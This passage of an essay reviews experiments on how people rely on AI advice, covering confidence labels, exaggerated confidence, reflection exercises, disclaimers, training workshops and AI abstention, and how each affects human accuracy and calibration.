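People with money at stake asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 among those without. That may explain some of the improvement in accuracy, but probably not all of it. In the last film experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically and money still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some people must have rejected an answer they were shown. Reminding people of the stakes before every question didn't make money more effective, since accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16% when these reminders were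 introduced.

Having money at stake gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them recognize when they are wrong. In the second film experiment, people with AI and money at stake lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 8 cents (own calculation). Both groups would have done better by declining every question. The extra caution didn't make people miss good advice, because the AI offered almost none. With a better AI, people who consulted it less would miss some right answers.

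Feedback shows people when they are wrong, and in Li and colleagues' income experiment it also reduced how much the AI's confidence influenced people's own. But feedback requires someone who knows the right answer. A teacher or a software company can provide answers to practice questions, whereas people usually ask a chatbot a real question because they don't know the answer.

### Showing how confident the AI is

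An AI could warn people about its weaker answers by showing its confidence in each one. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers wrote the advice and made it right on half of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone.

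On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Seven puzzles had misleading labels, which showed the reverse, and the other five had medium labels. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

Fregosi and colleagues' experiment shows how much the label on a particular answer helps or hurts people. They call these labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but even a well-calibrated AI gives some misleading labels. They didn't compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Every participant saw the same AI, and its high and low labels were misleading almost half the time, so someone who knew this should have ignored them. The comparison between labels is also imperfect, because the calibrated and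 miscalibrated sets contained different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, and one set may have been harder.

The labels influenced whether people followed the AI. When participants had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they gave up their answer about a third of the time if the label was high and about one time in eight if it was low. When they had a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they rejected it about a third of the time if the label was high and more than four times in five if it was low (own estimates from the published odds). A low label therefore protects people from bad advice but also makes them reject much more good advice.

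Fregosi and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were before and after the advice. They used these ratings in a combined score for sensible reliance but don't report separately how confidence changed, so the experiment can't show whether low labels made people less sure of the mistakes they still made.

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes work by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou. They recruited groups of 50 people for four tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. Participants gave an answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then move the slider. For about half the participants, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example by changing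 70% to 80%.

People who saw the exaggerated confidence figures were about 2% to 6% more accurate, depending on the task. The AI was better at these tasks than they were, but they tended to ignore its advice when the stated confidence was 60% or 70%. The exaggerated figures led them to take good advice they would otherwise have rejected, and only occasionally misled them.

It also made them about 5% to 15% more confident. If that figure covers all their answers, confidence rose more than accuracy. But the article also describes the increase as higher confidence in right answers, so it is unclear whether people became more overconfident.

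Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose a man is right 60% of the time and 60% sure on average, and he ignores any advice with a displayed confidence below 75%. If an AI that is right 70% of the time displays 70% confidence, he ignores it and stays at 60%. If it displays 80%, he follows it and is right 70% of the time. But if he takes the displayed figure at face value, he is 80% sure, so his calibration gap has grown from 0 to +10 percentage points.

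Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may help in simple settings but warn that misleading confidence is risky when the stakes are high or the task is hard. I think the results differ more because of how each team distorted the AI's confidence.

 

The Stanford researchers raised the displayed confidence for both right and wrong advice, so the answers with the highest confidence were still the most likely to be right. Fregosi and colleagues used misleading labels that reversed that order. People can benefit from an AI that exaggerates its confidence, as long as it still shows higher confidence for its better answers than for its worse ones.

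### Asking people to question their answers

Other remedies try to improve people's judgement of themselves rather than change the AI. Ma and colleagues compared three of them in their second study, in which 241 people predicted incomes without AI. A control group only made predictions and rated their confidence.

| Method | What participants did | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
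| Thinking the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Higher | Lower |
| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each prediction | Higher | No clear change |
| Feedback | First made 20 practice predictions, learning after each whether they were right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough | Higher | Lower |

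All three methods reduced mistakes, but they may not have made people doubt the mistakes that remained. Expected calibration error can fall when accuracy improves and confidence stays the same. None of the methods clearly reduced the share of answers that were both confident and wrong, although thinking the opposite and betting showed a slight trend in that direction.

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because the coins were worth too little (200 of them made a dollar). The betting rules may also be to blame. Participants won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so anyone more than 50% sure would earn the most on average by betting the maximum of ten coins. Someone who was 55% sure should have bet the same amount as someone who was 95% sure, so neither had any reason to work out exactly how sure they were. A payment based on the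 Brier score would give people a reason, because they do best under that rule by reporting their true confidence.

Each method has drawbacks. People found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding and complex than the other methods. Feedback required 20 extra predictions with known answers, so people got more practice than the control group, which may explain some of their better accuracy. People may also not notice that they need this help. The control group's confidence was the worst calibrated, but they considered it more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups considered theirs.

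In their third study, Ma and colleagues gave the feedback session to 57 people but not to 60 others. Everyone then predicted incomes with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right 75% of the time. The trained group's first answers were better calibrated and more often right. Their final answers were also more often right, and they rejected good advice less often.

However, they did not clearly accept bad advice less often, and they were not clearly more accurate when the AI disagreed with their first answer. They got 78% of the questions right before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice didn't significantly improve on that. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better unaided predictions.

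Training even did harm in some cases, because trained people more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer mistakes when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but more when it was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Knowing one's own limits is little protection against an AI that is confidently wrong. The study can't show whether training makes people less sure of wrong answers they take from an AI, because participants rated their confidence only before seeing its advice.

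In Ren's experiment, students did a reflection exercise after receiving ChatGPT's advice and before giving a final answer. They wrote down their own reason for the answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation. They accepted 39.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 62.4% among students who used ChatGPT freely. Reflection also removed about half of the added confidence. Final confidence averaged 72.3 with reflection, which was 3.9 points higher than among students without AI, while free use raised it by 7.7 points.

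This apparent success on both counts is uncertain because the confidence averages mix right and wrong answers, and the accuracy figures are as doubtful here as they were for free use. Ren reports that students who reflected got 75.1% of the questions right, but given the reported rates at which they matched ChatGPT's answers, they could have got at most about 54% right (own calculation). The same rates imply that they followed about 51% of the right advice, compared with 57% among students who used ChatGPT freely. If so, reflection also led them to follow less of the good advice, although Ren concludes that it mainly affected their use of bad advice.

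The reflection questions may have acted as a warning, because asking students what would make them reject a recommendation hints that they may need to. An experiment could test this by giving another group, instead of the reflection questions, a warning that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong. Reflection also added about 18 seconds to each of the 24 task questions, or about 7 minutes in total.

Answering before seeing the advice is a milder version of the same idea. It is not enough by itself, because all of Ren's students answered first, and those who then used ChatGPT freely still ended up with most of its wrong answers. In the face-matching study, answering first did not reduce the number of wrong answers that matched the AI's, and many people had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Answering first also takes up much of the time an AI could save, because people must work out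 every answer alone.

### Warnings, training and admitting ignorance

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a notice and two other changes to a chatbot's advice. They asked 400 people to answer two hard law-school reasoning questions and to estimate from photographs how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. They earned a bonus for accuracy both times.

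One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it. A third saw it with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth got guidance without a direct answer, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

The changes made people rely on bad advice less often, but generally made them rely less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions, where it also improved the calibration of people who followed the advice. Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but also made them significantly slower. Highlighting had the least effect on what people did and made them think less of the advice.

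Highlighting worked much better in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment with cars, where people could check the highlighted figure with one more query. People can't look up the answer to a logic question or count the beans in a photograph. A warning probably helps most when it points to a particular claim that the reader can easily check.

Bo and colleagues also found that in some cases confidence rose more after people made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one. This is worrying for a judgement-first design with bonuses, since both features are supposed to make people more careful. But each person answered only four questions, so the study needs repeating with more questions per person.

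Training takes longer than a warning but might teach people what to look for. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and why they make mistakes, and practised judging and improving the models' answers. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

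The 76 pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% among 40 pupils who hadn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their own final answers were modestly better. They didn't clearly reject more of the good suggestions.

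The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues recorded pupils' confidence before they consulted the chatbot but did not examine whether the workshop changed their confidence in their final answers. The test two days later also doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

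Training could also correct mistaken beliefs about how often an AI is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving the public simple summaries of how well a system performs, because a score on a technical benchmark means little to most users. People in the film quiz may have been confident because they expected the AI to do much better than it did, and summaries like these would address that expectation. The proposal still needs to be tested.

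An AI could also express uncertainty in its answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the exact wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed answers less when the wording was less certain. As with low-confidence labels, people may also reject uncertainly worded answers that are right.

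A more drastic option is for the AI to decline to answer. None of these experiments tested that, but the film quiz suggests an upper limit on the benefit. If the model had declined every question it was going to get wrong, the calibration gap would have been close to 2 points instead of 66, because participants would have been in nearly the same position as people without AI.

A real system would decline some questions it would have got right and still get others wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a woman who always follows it is 70% sure of each answer. A more cautious version declines 20 questions, including 15 that it would have got wrong. It is now right on 65 of the 80 it answers, so she should be 81% sure of those. If she gets half of the other 20 right, she makes 25 mistakes instead of 30. She has good reason to doubt the ten she made alone, but she will be 81%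 sure, rather than 70%, of the 15 that came from the AI.
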